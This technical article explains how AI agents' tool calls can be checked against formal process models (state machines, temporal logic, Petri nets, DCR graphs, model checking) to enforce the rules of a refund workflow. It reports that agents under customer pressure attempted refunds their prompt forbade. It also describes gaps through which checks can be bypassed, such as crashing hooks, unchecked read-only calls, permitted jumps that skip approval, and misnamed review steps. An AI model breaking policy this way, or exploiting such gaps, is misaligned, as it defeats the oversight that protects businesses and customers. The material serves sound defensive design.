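# Checking AI agents against state machines of permitted business processes

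## How an agent's work becomes a checkable sequence of events

A business process is a series of activities that an organisation carries out in a more or less fixed order to reach a result, such as paying an invoice, admitting a patient or refunding a purchase. Most organisations have rules about the order. For example, a clerk must look up the customer before opening the order file, and a manager must sign before a large sum leaves the account. Companies now hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by choosing software functions to run and reading the results. Each step leaves a structured record, so a program can compare the agent's steps with an explicit model of the process. This check can happen before the agent goes into service, while it works, or after the work is over.

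### From tool calls to traces

An agent runs in a loop between a language model and ordinary software. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's application sends the model the conversation so far and a list of available tools, each with a name and the arguments it takes. The model answers either with text or with a tool call, a structured request to run one function, such as issue_refund with an order number and an amount. The application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting a tool. Because the model never runs a function itself, the application's code is the natural place to check each request before running it.

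*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines each recorded step as an event with four parts: the tool, its arguments, the relevant state of the company's systems just before the call (for instance, which card paid for the order), and the tool's output. A check that runs before the call can use only the first three, because the output doesn't exist yet.

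People who study business processes also group events into cases. A case is a single run of the process, here one customer's request for one refund. Each event belongs to a case and records an activity, and a trace is the ordered sequence of events in one case. An agent that handles forty refund requests produces one log and forty traces. Events are grouped by case because an approval in one customer's case must not permit a refund in another's.

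A program that reads only tool calls misses anything said in the chat. If a rule requires the customer to say yes before the agent changes an order, and the customer says yes in the chat, the program can't detect that the condition was met. Kamath and colleagues ran into this problem and added a tool called action_confirmed, whose only effect is to record the customer's consent in the trace.

### A refund process as a state machine

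Take an online shop whose refund agent has six tools: identify_customer, get_order, check_eligibility, request_approval, issue_refund and notify. The shop has four rules:

- Identification comes before any access to an order.
- A refund above 200 euros needs the approval of a human employee.
- One approval covers one refund.
- A notification to the customer follows every refund.

Although the shop is invented, its first rule comes from the retail policy in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for testing agents. The successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps the rule. The agent must find the customer's record by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already supplied a user ID. The same policy allows at most one tool call at a time, which gives every trace a definite order.

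A finite state machine is a finite set of states with labelled transitions between them. One state is the start, and one or more are accepting, meaning that a trace may properly end there. To check a trace, a program begins at the start state and follows, for each event, the transition that carries its label. The machine permits the trace if a transition exists at every step and the last one leads to an accepting state. For a refund above 200 euros, the machine looks like this, with Closed as its only accepting state:

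| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Start | identify_customer (no match) | Start |
| Start | identify_customer (match) | Identified |
| Identified | get_order | Order read |
| Order read | check_eligibility (not eligible) | Closed |
| Order read | check_eligibility (eligible) | Eligible |
| Eligible | request_approval | Waiting |
| Waiting | refused | Closed |
| Waiting | approved | Approved |
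| Approved | issue_refund | Refunded |
| Refunded | notify | Closed |

The events "approved" and "refused" are not tool calls. They record an employee's decision, which the agent can request but not make.

Suppose a customer returns a coffee machine that cost 340 euros. The trace identify_customer (match), get_order, check_eligibility (eligible), request_approval, approved, issue_refund, notify follows the table one row at a time and ends in Closed, so the state machine permits it. If the payment system is slow to answer and the agent tries again, a second issue_refund follows the first. The first has already moved the case to Refunded, and the only row that starts from Refunded has the label notify, so the state machine rejects the trace at the second issue_refund. This happens even if the two calls are identical, because the case is in a different state when each one arrives.

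The table is also stricter than the four rules. It has no row for a second get_order, though rereading an order does no harm, and none for a notify after a refusal, which a considerate shop would probably want. A careful designer would add both rows. Other notations include Petri nets and sets of separate rules, and some make such accidental prohibitions less likely.

### Rules about order, in words and in logic

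"No order access before identification" is a safety property, which means that a violation is visible after finitely many events and no later event can undo it. If the agent calls get_order before identifying the customer, that call breaks the rule, and identifying the customer afterwards does not repair it. *Defining Liveness*, a set of lecture slides on the theory, refers to "an identifiable point" at which an observer can recognise the violation.

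"A notification follows every refund" is a liveness property, a rule that something must eventually happen. A trace that has just reached issue_refund has not broken it, because notify may come next or after ten other events. No unfinished trace can permanently break such a rule. Both safety and liveness rules are necessary. As the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, so a refund agent that never issued a refund would pass if it were checked only for safety.

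In the general theory, where a program may run forever, only an infinite run can violate a liveness property. Refund cases end, though, and a notification that hasn't been sent by the time a case closes is definitely missing. The log must therefore record when a case closes. Kamath and colleagues append a special end event to the trace, and when the model tries to finish, their program tests whether the trace may stop there. Until then, they count a trace as compliant as long as some continuation could still satisfy the rules.

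(Papers on agents do not always keep the two words apart. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, call any temporal formula over an agent's plan a safety property, and the notification rule would count as one.)

Such rules are usually written exactly in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf). It uses the same notation as the older linear temporal logic (LTL) but interprets it over traces that end, an approach De Giacomo and Vardi examined in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024) notes that the same formula can have very different properties in the two logics. A formula that only an infinite trace could violate in LTL may have a finite counterexample in LTLf, as the notification rule did when the case closed.

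*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) builds the logic from event names, "not", "and", and two temporal operators, X for "next" and U for "until". The other operators are abbreviations of these, including F for "eventually", G for "always", and a weak form of "next", written Xw here. Weak next also holds when there is no next event. In the formulas below, identify_customer stands for a successful identification, ¬ means "not", ∨ means "or" and → means "if ... then".

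`(¬get_order U identify_customer) ∨ G ¬get_order`

In words, the rule is that either no order access happens until the customer has been identified, or no order access happens at all. The second half is needed because "until" requires the awaited event to happen eventually. Without the second half, a customer who gives up before identification would cause a violation, even though the agent never opened an order.

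`G (issue_refund → F notify)`

Read aloud: always, if a refund goes out, then eventually a notification does too.

`G (issue_refund → Xw ((¬issue_refund U approved) ∨ G ¬issue_refund))`

The formula requires that after any refund, either no further refund happens until a new approval arrives, or none happens for the rest of the case. The double refund of the coffee machine violates it at the second issue_refund. It is slightly stricter than the shop's rule, because it forbids two refunds in a row even if two approvals were collected in advance. However, it does not restrict the first refund. Replacing the two event names in the first formula with issue_refund and approved gives a formula that requires an approval before the first refund.

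Some writers find it easier to state rules in terms of past events. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025), which uses LTLf for business processes, includes the operators "yesterday" and "since". With these, the identification rule can be stated as "at every order access, an identification has already happened".

### Three moments for a check

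A check can run before deployment, before each tool call, or after the case has closed. What it can find out differs each time.

Before deployment, an agent has a design but no traces. Some agents follow an explicit graph of steps, which a program can search without running the agent. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules of human approval. It deletes every human-review step from the graph and then looks for a remaining route from the start to the sensitive tool. If it finds one, the design allows a refund that no employee has reviewed. The method is useful only if the graph restricts which tools can follow which. When an agent may call any of its six tools at any turn, every tool leads to every other, and the search always finds a route that skips review.

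Before each tool call, the program has the trace so far and one proposed event, so it can stop a forbidden refund before the money leaves the account. It cannot check whether the notification will be sent, because that depends on what the agent does next.

After the case has closed, the whole trace is available, and a checker can tell for certain whether the notification rule was met. By then the refund has gone out, so the finding can be used to audit the case, make corrections and revise the process.

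In their survey of 38 studies, Dantas and colleagues counted 15 with checks before execution, 8 during it and 6 afterwards; the other 9 were not tied to a particular time. The first group includes both deployment checks and programs that examine an agent's complete plan for a single task before the first step.

### An instruction and a condition

The simplest way to impose the shop's rules is to write them into the prompt, the text that the model receives at the start. The model reads them alongside the customer's messages and the tool results, and they affect which tool call it is likely to produce. But the application will execute that call whether or not it follows the rules. Anthropic describes the instruction files of its coding agent, Claude Code, as "context rather than enforced configuration". Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) states that "an instruction is the wrong tool"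 for something that must never happen. The model will follow an instruction most of the time, but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it reads contains hostile instructions.

Kamath and colleagues ran agents on the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench with the policy in the prompt and no other safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93.0% of tasks and GPT-5 in 91.9%. The researchers then wrote 17 retail tasks in which the simulated customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 23.5% of these, or 4 of the 17, and GPT-5 in 70.6%. In one scenario, the customer paid for an order by credit card but wants the refund sent to a PayPal account, and threatens to complain. Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though the prompt explicitly ruled it out. When a program outside the model checked every proposed call against the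 same policy in formal notation, both models conformed in 100% of tasks in both sets. This result is less surprising than the others, because a call that broke the encoded rules could not run.

A check that runs outside the model can enforce a rule even if the model would not obey it. According to Anthropic's *hooks guide*, a developer using Claude Code can register a script that receives the name and arguments of each proposed tool call. If the script exits with code 2, Claude Code blocks the call and gives the model the reason as feedback.

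Whether a script can check every tool call depends on how it is connected to the agent. If the script crashes with an error code other than the one that blocks a call, Claude Code by default lets the call proceed. Web search and a few other tools run on Anthropic's servers, and the application usually learns of those calls only after they have finished. Checks can also skip some calls by design. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) checks refunds and other calls that change records against facts the agent has already retrieved, but lets read-only calls through unchecked. This design would catch a refund on an undelivered order but would miss a call to get_order before identify_customer, because get_order changes nothing.

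A check outside the model may also ignore the order of events. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, sells a gateway that it says evaluates every agent request passing through it before the tool becomes available. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool with a spending cap. Each policy's decision depends on the caller, the tool and the arguments, but not on earlier calls, so it would be the same for both coffee-machine refunds. To tell them apart, the checking program has to store some information between calls. For the refund state machine, it only needs to store which of eight states each open case is in.

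## Ways to write down what a process permits

The refund table rejects a second get_order, although none of the shop's four rules forbids one. The reason is the kind of model the table belongs to. A procedural model lays out the permitted sequences step by step, as state machines and flow charts do. A declarative model lists rules and leaves the sequences open. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) describes procedural models as "closed", because they forbid whatever they do not specify, and declarative ones as "open". (Software developers also use "declarative" for agents that a configuration file defines, as in *A Declarative Language for Building And Orchestrating LLM-Powered Agent Workflows* (2025). Such a file can still prescribe a fixed order of steps.)

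### The refund process as a set of rules

Declare is a language of ready-made rule patterns. Each pattern has a fixed meaning in LTLf and blanks for activity names, so a designer can use it without reading the formula. Three patterns cover the shop's rules:

- Precedence(identify_customer, get_order): a successful identification comes somewhere before every get_order.
- Alternate precedence(approved, issue_refund): an approval comes before every refund, with no other refund in between.
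- Response(issue_refund, notify): a notification comes somewhere after every refund.

As written, the approval rule applies to every refund. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an extended version of Declare whose rules can include conditions on data and time. Adding the condition "amount above 200 euros" to issue_refund limits the approval rule to refunds above that amount. In the paper's own example, hip surgery must follow the assessment within 36 hours if the patient's temperature is at most 37 degrees.

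An agent might reread the order after the approval arrives, perhaps to confirm the amount. The trace is then identify_customer (match), get_order, check_eligibility (eligible), request_approval, approved, get_order, issue_refund, notify. The state machine rejects this trace because it is in Approved when the second get_order arrives, and the only transition from that state is issue_refund. The three Declare rules accept the trace because the customer was identified earlier and the other two rules do not concern get_order.

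The same openness also permits worse traces. The trace identify_customer (match), approved, issue_refund, notify satisfies all three rules, even though the agent never opened the order or checked whether the customer was eligible. The shop's written rules don't mention eligibility, and the state machine requires the check only because its designer included it in the path. Forgetting a rule in a declarative model can therefore allow an improper refund, which is worse than blocking a harmless step, as a forgotten row in a procedural model does. Adding a precedence rule that requires a positive eligibility check before the refund would close this gap.

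It is easier to add a rule to a declarative model, which lists constraints, than to a flow chart. *Declarative Event-Based Workflow as Distributed Dynamic Condition Response Graphs* (Hildebrandt and Mukkamala, 2011) gives the example of a Danish hospital where a doctor must sign after prescribing medicine and must not sign an empty record. The hospital allows two prescriptions under one signature, but a simple flow chart that goes from prescribing to signing rules this out, so a correct chart needs a loop. If the hospital then requires a nurse to give the medicine, but only after the signature, the designer has to change both the loop and the condition for leaving it. In a declarative model, the designer can add the new constraints without changing the old ones.

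A designer can also give a procedural model an open reading, in which the model ignores every activity it does not contain. Alman, Cohen and colleagues (2026) propose this in *On the Hybrid Nature of ABPMS Process Frames*. To check a trace, a program deletes the events for activities outside the model and tests what remains. Several models can then govern one case together, and the case conforms if every model accepts its own part of the trace. Under this reading, the refund table would ignore a call to a new track_parcel tool but still reject the second get_order, because the table contains get_order. The danger is that a new tool such as issue_voucher would also pass unchecked until somebody wrote a rule for it.

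### DCR graphs

Dynamic condition response (DCR) graphs are another declarative notation. A program that checks an LTLf rule usually translates it into a state machine first, and the resulting states may mean little to the person who wrote the rule. Hildebrandt and Mukkamala wanted the state of a running case to be visible in the drawing itself. A DCR graph therefore records three facts about each event: whether it has happened, whether it is pending (it still has to happen), and whether it is currently included in the process. Four kinds of arrow connect the events:

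- Condition: one event must happen before another can.
- Response: when one event happens, another becomes pending.
- Include: one event brings another into the process.
- Exclude: one event takes another out of the process.

An event can happen if the process currently includes it and all its included conditions have already happened. In the refund process, identify_customer is a condition for get_order, and issue_refund starts out excluded until "approved" includes it. When the coffee-machine refund goes out, issue_refund excludes itself and makes notify pending. If the agent then retries the refund, the retry fails because issue_refund is excluded. The case can properly end once no included event is pending, which here means after notify. *Distributed and Adversarial Resistant Workflow Execution on the Algorand Blockchain* (2022) describes another kind of arrow, called a "milestone", that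 blocks one event while another is pending. The shop could use a milestone to block any new refund until the customer has been notified of the last one.

Danish public authorities already run case-management systems on DCR graphs, according to *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that the graphs become hard to understand beyond 20 to 30 activities.

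### Petri nets, one mark at a time

Some processes have steps that can run in parallel. Suppose the shop now pays a refund only after the goods have come back. The employee's decision and the parcel's arrival are independent, and either may come first. A Petri net can represent this directly, using places, which hold marks, and transitions, which stand for actions. (Most papers call the marks "tokens", but in work on language models a token is a unit of text.) A transition can fire if each of its input places holds at least one mark. Firing removes one mark from every input place and adds one to every output place. The distribution of marks over the places is called the marking, and it is the current state of the case.

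For a successful refund above 200 euros, the net looks like this:

| Transition | Takes a mark from | Puts a mark in |
|---|---|---|
| identify_customer (match) | Start | Identified |
| get_order | Identified | Order read |
| check_eligibility (eligible) | Order read | To approve, Return awaited |
| request_approval | To approve | Waiting |
| approved | Waiting | Approved |
| goods_received | Return awaited | Returned |
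| issue_refund | Approved, Returned | Refunded |
| notify | Refunded | Closed |

The case begins with a single mark in Start. Identification and the order lookup each move it one place forward. The eligibility check then replaces that mark with two, one for each branch. If the parcel arrives first, goods_received moves a mark from Return awaited to Returned, but the refund still cannot fire because Approved is empty. After the request and the approval, both of the refund's input places hold a mark, and issue_refund removes both. A second refund cannot fire because the two places are then empty.

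A state machine could do the same, but it would need a state for every combination of progress on the two branches. The difference is small in this example, where the state machine would need six states and the Petri net needs five places. With ten independent tasks, each either done or not done, a state machine needs 1,024 states, while a Petri net needs 20 places.

A net can also count events, because a place can hold more than one mark. If an employee could approve twice, two approvals and two returned parcels would put two marks each in Approved and Returned, and the net would then permit two refunds in a row. The shop's rule allows this, but the stricter LTLf version of the rule does not.

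### Can every case finish?

A workflow net is a Petri net with one start place and one end place, in which every other place and transition lies on a path between the two. The Dutch computer scientist Wil van der Aalst defined a standard test for such nets, called soundness. As *Markings in Perpetual Free-Choice Nets Are Fully Characterized by Their Enabled Transitions* (2018) states it, a sound net meets three conditions:

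- Option to complete: from every marking that a case can reach, it can still reach the marking with one mark in the end place and none elsewhere.
- Proper completion: once a mark is in the end place, all other places are empty.
- No dead transitions: every transition can fire in some case.

The net in the table is sound, but it can't handle a refusal. Suppose the designer adds two transitions. The first, refused, moves the mark from Waiting to a new place, Refused. The second, cancel_return, takes a mark from Refused and one from Return awaited and closes the case. This works if the employee refuses while the parcel is still on its way and cancel_return fires at once. If the parcel has already arrived, its mark is in Returned, so neither cancel_return nor any other transition can fire. The net has therefore lost its option to complete, and a program that checked an agent against it would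 reject every further call.

Letting refused put its mark straight into Closed ensures that the case always reaches Closed, but it leaves a mark behind in the parcel branch. The shop has then closed the file on a coffee machine that is sitting in its warehouse. This breaks proper completion. It also breaks the option to complete, because every transition in a workflow net puts out at least one mark, so the leftover can never disappear. *Incentive Alignment of Business Processes* (2020) proves that safe nets, in which no place ever holds more than one mark, complete properly if they have the option to complete.

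The correct repair keeps cancel_return and adds a send_back transition, which takes its marks from Refused and Returned. An escalation step that needs a mark in both Approved and Refused, for example, would be a dead transition. It could never fire because the employee decides only once.

A program can test for soundness by adding one transition that carries the mark from the end place back to the start. According to *Deciding Reachability and the Covering Problem with Diagnostics* (2026), the original net is sound exactly when the extended net is live and bounded. A net is live if every transition can always become possible again, and bounded if marks cannot pile up in any place without limit. However, soundness does not ensure that the process includes the right steps. If the designer deleted the whole approval branch, the net would still be sound, and the agent could refund any sum without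 approval.

Rules can block a case too. A DCR graph deadlocks if an event is pending but no event can happen, for instance when two pending events are conditions for each other.

For safe and sound workflow nets, the choice between a net and a set of rules is one of convenience. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* proves that a program can translate any such net into Declare rules that accept exactly the same traces, using only three rule patterns. The translation also makes a closed model's restrictions explicit. For example, the place Identified becomes an alternate precedence rule, which requires a new identification before every get_order. This rule forbids rereading the order without identifying again, a restriction the shop never requested.

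### An engine that calls the model

Companies mostly draw their processes in BPMN (Business Process Model and Notation), a standard kind of flow chart. Its boxes are tasks, its diamonds are gateways where the path splits or joins, and its arrows show the order. Workflow engines such as Camunda read the diagram and run the process from it. One way to combine a process model with a language model is to have the engine determine the next step and call the language model only within individual steps. The alternative is to let the agent choose its own steps and use the process model only to limit which steps it can choose.

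*From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (Fillies, Fillies and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine-led system named SemTalk, which compiles a BPMN diagram into a graph for LangGraph, a software framework for running agents. An ordinary task becomes fixed logic. An "agentic task" becomes a loop in which a language model can reason and call tools until it has finished that one step. An exclusive gateway becomes a function that uses the stored data, not the model, to pick one branch, and a parallel join waits until all its branches have arrived. In the refund process, a model might judge from the customer's photographs whether the coffee machine is damaged, but it could not decide to skip the approval. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026), which also converts BPMN diagrams into agents, describes executing the diagrams reliably, while preserving their exact meaning and coping with unstructured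 inputs, as an open challenge.

An engine can also run on a declarative model. In the chatbot that Chalkidis and colleagues built for Danish government guidelines, a DCR engine picks the next question and a language model interprets the citizen's answer. When the bot asks whether a citizen lives with an infected person, the model interprets "No way, it is my neighbor" as "No". The engine will not skip an obligation, but it cannot detect a misreading that is still a valid answer, such as a "Yes" where the citizen meant "No". The process then finishes in a permitted state based on a wrong answer, so the bot shows each interpretation and lets the citizen correct it.

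Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-Code*, argue most forcefully for the engine. Loops, branches and sequences need exact execution, which ordinary code provides, whereas a language model samples each decision and sometimes gets it wrong. If each of 50 decisions is independently right 99% of the time, the whole run is right about 61% of the time. Real agents sometimes notice and repair their mistakes, so this figure is too low for many tasks. On OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, their program-led agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.8% of tasks in 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists the same model at 72.1% with up to 100 steps. Since that baseline came from a different set-up, program control may not explain the whole gain. Qi and colleagues concede that exploratory tasks with no known structure may go better when the model leads.

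Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They had three models translate old COBOL programs into Python with the same prompts and tools, and varied only whether fixed code or the model chose the order of steps. The translations matched the original on 96.1% to 96.9% of test inputs under fixed code, compared with 95.8% to 96.4% under model control. The worst runs were also slightly better under fixed code, and model control used up to 3.5 times as many tokens. But for all three models, a larger share of runs passed every test under model control (90.6% to 93.7%) than under fixed code (87.2% to 91.0%).

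An engine also makes a refund process easier to audit. It records each step under its name in the diagram, so an auditor can see which branch a case took and what data that choice was based on.

### An agent within a frame

The main argument for using an agent is that it can handle situations nobody included in the diagram. Suppose the coffee machine caught fire and the customer has nothing to send back. In the Petri net, the case can never move past the step that requires the parcel. An agent bound only by the shop's four original rules could ask for a photograph, explain the situation to an employee and request approval.

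*Agentic Business Process Management*, a manifesto by Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues (2026), calls this arrangement "framed autonomy", in which agents choose their own steps within a frame of rules and restrictions. The manifesto separates an operational frame, which prescribes what the agent does, from a normative frame, which sets the limits it must respect. For a student assignment that arrives late, an operational frame might prescribe looking up the student, recording the details in a database and sending an email. A normative frame might only forbid deleting the rejected assignment without informing the student, and leave the order of steps to the agent. The refund table is closer to an operational frame, and the shop's four rules are closer to a normative one.

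The manifesto lists both writing frames down and enforcing them in real systems as unsolved problems. It defines framing as restricting agents "through their knowledge and goals". If that meant only describing the frame in a prompt, nothing would stop an agent from breaking it.

Frames can also be soft, meaning that their rules can be broken at a penalty. Wittlinger and colleagues give each rule a penalty, and their planning tool searches for the way to finish a case with the lowest total penalty. This is useful when rules conflict, as they can in medicine, but the recommended plan may break a rule with a low penalty, so a shop that never wants an unapproved refund needs a hard limit.

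*AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how much it helps an agent to see each result before it chooses the next step. The test uses 650 company procedures with 3,220 variations in inputs and conditions. In one condition, a model wrote a complete workflow before it saw any concrete input, and software then ran the workflow without the model. In the other, the model chose one tool call at a time. The main score averages how well the steps match a reference run and whether the right changes result. Choosing step by step scored higher for every model, but the lead shrank from 40.67 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 8.53 for Claude Opus 5 Thinking. Choosing step by step also took about 23 times as many model calls.

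This result is weak evidence against workflows that people have written and tested. The reference runs came from a fixed workflow for each procedure, so a perfect fixed workflow existed every time, and the gap measures how hard it is for a model to write one in advance. For the same reason, none of the variations resembled the case of the burnt coffee machine, in which no prepared path works.

### Mixtures of the two

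*Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes how agents handle new problems first, and software then turns proven paths from their traces into fixed workflows. A run steered by agents uses 10,000 to 50,000 tokens, while a fixed workflow uses no language model. Rare branches, such as a refusal after the parcel has arrived, may be missing from the traces and therefore from the workflow.

IBM's CUGA FLO combines both roles in a single run. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (Fournier and Limonad, 2026) describes it as a layer of agents around an existing workflow engine. The engine runs the BPMN diagram and pauses at chosen points to consult an agent. One kind of agent carries out tasks, and another picks the branch at a gateway after ordinary code evaluates the gateway's condition. A "flow agent" watches selected arrows and can recommend skipping the next step,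 jumping to a later one, swapping two steps, adding or removing a step, or ending the process. A permission list outside the language model specifies which of these changes the process allows. If the agent recommends a prohibited change, the harness substitutes a safe default, such as carrying on.

In Fournier and Limonad's loan example, an applicant's credit score of 0.82 exceeds the threshold of 0.6, so the gateway routes the case to approval. The flow agent then reads a policy that places this applicant under a regulatory restriction, and sends the case to rejection instead. The policy is a plain text file, so the bank can change it without editing the diagram. An ordinary condition on the applicant's number would have produced the same result, so the example does not show that the agent can handle unexpected cases. Fournier and Limonad report no measurements beyond such worked cases.

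They write that the engine makes non-conforming execution "physically impossible". Whether it does depends on the permission list. The loan process prohibits skipping the next step but permits jumping to any remaining task, which can also skip steps. In the refund process, a flow agent with permission to jump could go straight from the eligibility check to issue_refund, skipping the approval. The list applies to the whole process, so the shop could not use it to allow jumps at one arrow and forbid them at another. Adding or removing steps makes the engine rebuild the diagram while the case is running, so a proof that the original diagram was sound no longer covers the one in use.

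## Checking workflows and protocols before deployment

An engine that runs a fixed diagram can follow only a limited number of paths, so a program can examine all of them before deployment. This method, called model checking, explores every state the system can reach and returns a path to a violation if one exists. Soundness, the standard test for workflow nets, covers only whether cases can finish properly and whether every step can occur. Model checking can also test an organisation's own rules, such as the shop's rule that one approval covers one refund.

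### Searching every path of a refund workflow

Suppose the shop builds its refund agent as a graph of steps for refunds above 200 euros. After the eligibility check, the case goes to an employee for approval. A developer later adds a branch for urgent complaints that goes straight from the eligibility check to issue_refund. An older edge in the graph repeats issue_refund when the payment system responds slowly.

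The approval rule becomes an automaton with three states: "no approval", "approval ready" and "violated". Each case starts in "no approval". The event "approved" moves the automaton to "approval ready", and issue_refund then uses up the approval and returns the automaton to "no approval". If issue_refund occurs in "no approval", the automaton moves to "violated" and stays there. All other events leave the state unchanged.

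The current step alone does not show whether the rule holds, because a case can arrive at issue_refund with or without an approval. The checker therefore tracks pairs, each made of the step just taken and the resulting state of the automaton. The set of these pairs, with the moves between them, is called the product of the graph and the automaton. Starting from the first step, the checker adds every pair that is one move away, and continues until it finds no new ones:

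| Pair | Step just taken | State of the rule | Possible next pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | identify_customer | no approval | 2 |
| 2 | get_order | no approval | 3 |
| 3 | check_eligibility | no approval | 4, 9 |
| 4 | request_approval | no approval | 5, 6 |
| 5 | refused | no approval | 8 |
| 6 | approved | approval ready | 7 |
| 7 | issue_refund | no approval | 8, 9 |
| 8 | notify | no approval | none (case closed) |
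| 9 | issue_refund | violated | none (search stops) |

The table leaves out failed identifications and ineligible orders. Eight steps and three rule states could form 24 pairs, but the search reaches only these nine. The shortest route to the violation is 1, 2, 3, 9, which is the urgent branch. The checker returns this route as a counterexample, so the developer can see which edge to remove.

After the developer removes the urgent branch, a second search still reaches pair 9, through pairs 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7. On this path, the customer is refunded twice for the coffee machine. A search only for routes that avoid human review would find the urgent branch but miss the retry, because every remaining route to the refund goes through an employee. The search over pairs finds the retry because the automaton records that the first refund used up the approval.

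### Why the result holds for any model

At pair 3, a language model might read an angry email and decide whether the complaint is urgent. The checker follows both branches, since it assumes the model could make any choice the graph offers. Xavier and colleagues prove that if the product contains no violation, no run of the workflow can break the rule, because every actual run is one of the paths the checker explored. The check doesn't use the model or its prompt, so the result still holds if the shop changes either one, or if a customer hides instructions in an email, as long as the software still follows the graph.

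*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the model as a "non-deterministic adversary", and calls this the strongest position available to a method that does not depend on the model's internals. It mentions probabilistic model checking as an alternative, which could show how a system behaves on average but requires assumptions about how the model generates its output.

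The proofs in *Lean4Agent* (2026) assume that a model step can produce the required result whenever its starting conditions hold. They can cover what the steps achieve, such as a correct judgement of eligibility, but they no longer apply if the model gets a step wrong. A search of the refund graph doesn't need this assumption, but it checks only the order of steps, so a refund of 3,400 euros instead of 340 would pass as long as an employee had given some approval first.

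Treating every branch as possible also causes false alarms. Suppose one graph handles refunds of all sizes, and ordinary code sends those up to 200 euros directly to payment. The graph then has a path without approval, and a checker that ignores the path's condition will report a violation, even though no large refund can take that path. Xavier and colleagues' tool, Agentproof, ignores such conditions, and they have not measured how many false alarms result.

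### What Agentproof found

General model checkers such as SPIN need a description of the system in a special language. For an email workflow with eight nodes, Xavier and colleagues estimate about 60 lines. Agentproof extracts the graph from the developer's code instead. It reads four frameworks, which represent workflows in different ways. LangGraph has explicit nodes and edges, and CrewAI has a list of tasks. In AutoGen, the graph follows from the order in which agents speak, and in Google ADK from how the developer nests agents inside one another. Agentproof converts all of these into a single kind of graph and runs six structural checks:

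- The start leads to every exit.
- Every node that the start leads to also leads to some exit.
- Every node except an exit has an outgoing edge.
- Every edge that leaves a router, a node that chooses between branches, is marked as conditional.
- The graph contains a human step. (A stricter option requires one on every path to a sensitive tool.)
- Every tool node names its tools.

Agentproof has a small language for rules about order, with seven kinds of expression, such as "never a" and "after a, b must follow before a happens again". It compiles each rule into an automaton, usually with two or three states, and searches the product of that automaton and the workflow graph. It can also run the same automata on live events.

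The language cannot refer to past events, which makes approval rules awkward to write. One example policy, meant to require approval for deployments, is `tool:deploy -> F tool:approve`. By the paper's definition, a deployment approved only afterwards satisfies this policy. The same form would be too weak for the shop's notification rule. Its automaton reaches "violated" only if a second refund occurs before a notification, so a workflow that refunds once and ends without notifying the customer would pass.

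Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves, with 5 to 12 nodes each. It found structural defects in 5 of them (27% in the paper) and no human step in 10 (55%). In one workflow, emails of normal priority reached a drafting step that had no connection to the sending step. In another, brainstorming agents took turns forever because no edge led to the exit. The researchers deliberately included known mistakes and warn that these rates show what the tool can detect, not how common such defects are in real systems.

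The figure for missing human steps warrants further caution, because the check flags any workflow without a human step, even if the task is harmless. The paper reports a precision of 0.75 for this check, with one false positive, but excludes arguable cases from the calculation. This implies that only three of the ten findings were clear violations and six were arguable.

The researchers also generated ten random runs of each workflow, 180 in all, and compared them with the product search. The search found every violation of the order rules that appeared in the random runs and one that did not, in which no human reviewed a drafted email. No product had more than 24 pairs. The structural checks took about a tenth of a second on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

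All these results depend on extracting the right graph. In LangGraph, Agentproof recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a step called manager_signoff for a language-model step and raise a false alarm. Worse, a model step called humanize_reply could pass as human review. Some frameworks also let a workflow change while it runs, in which case the earlier result does not cover the new graph.

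### Agents that run in a free loop

Many agents have no graph to extract. Sikaroudi (2026) describes the usual design in *Concordat*: the model receives every tool at every turn, with a prompt that asks it to use them in the right order. A graph of such an agent would allow any tool at any time, so the search finds a violation of the approval rule however careful the agent is. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of ways to optimise agent workflows, notes that reusable templates suit verification because a program can check them before deployment, while more dynamic methods leave part of the structure open until the agent runs.

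Sikaroudi's software library, Concordat, restores the graph by withholding tools. The developer marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. Before the agent runs, the library checks that every state is reachable and can lead to a final one. At run time, the library shows the model only the tools that are legal in the current state and rejects any other call.

Concordat also checks agents derived from an existing one. Suppose the original agent must verify the customer's identity, propose a refund and obtain a human's approval before it reaches the state "refunded". If a derived agent adds an instant_refund tool that leads straight to "refunded", the library finds the bypass by searching pairs of old and new states, and rejects the new agent. The check compares only states and steps that the two agents share by name, so a derived agent could still pass if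 it added a tool that pays out money and then returns the agent to its previous state.

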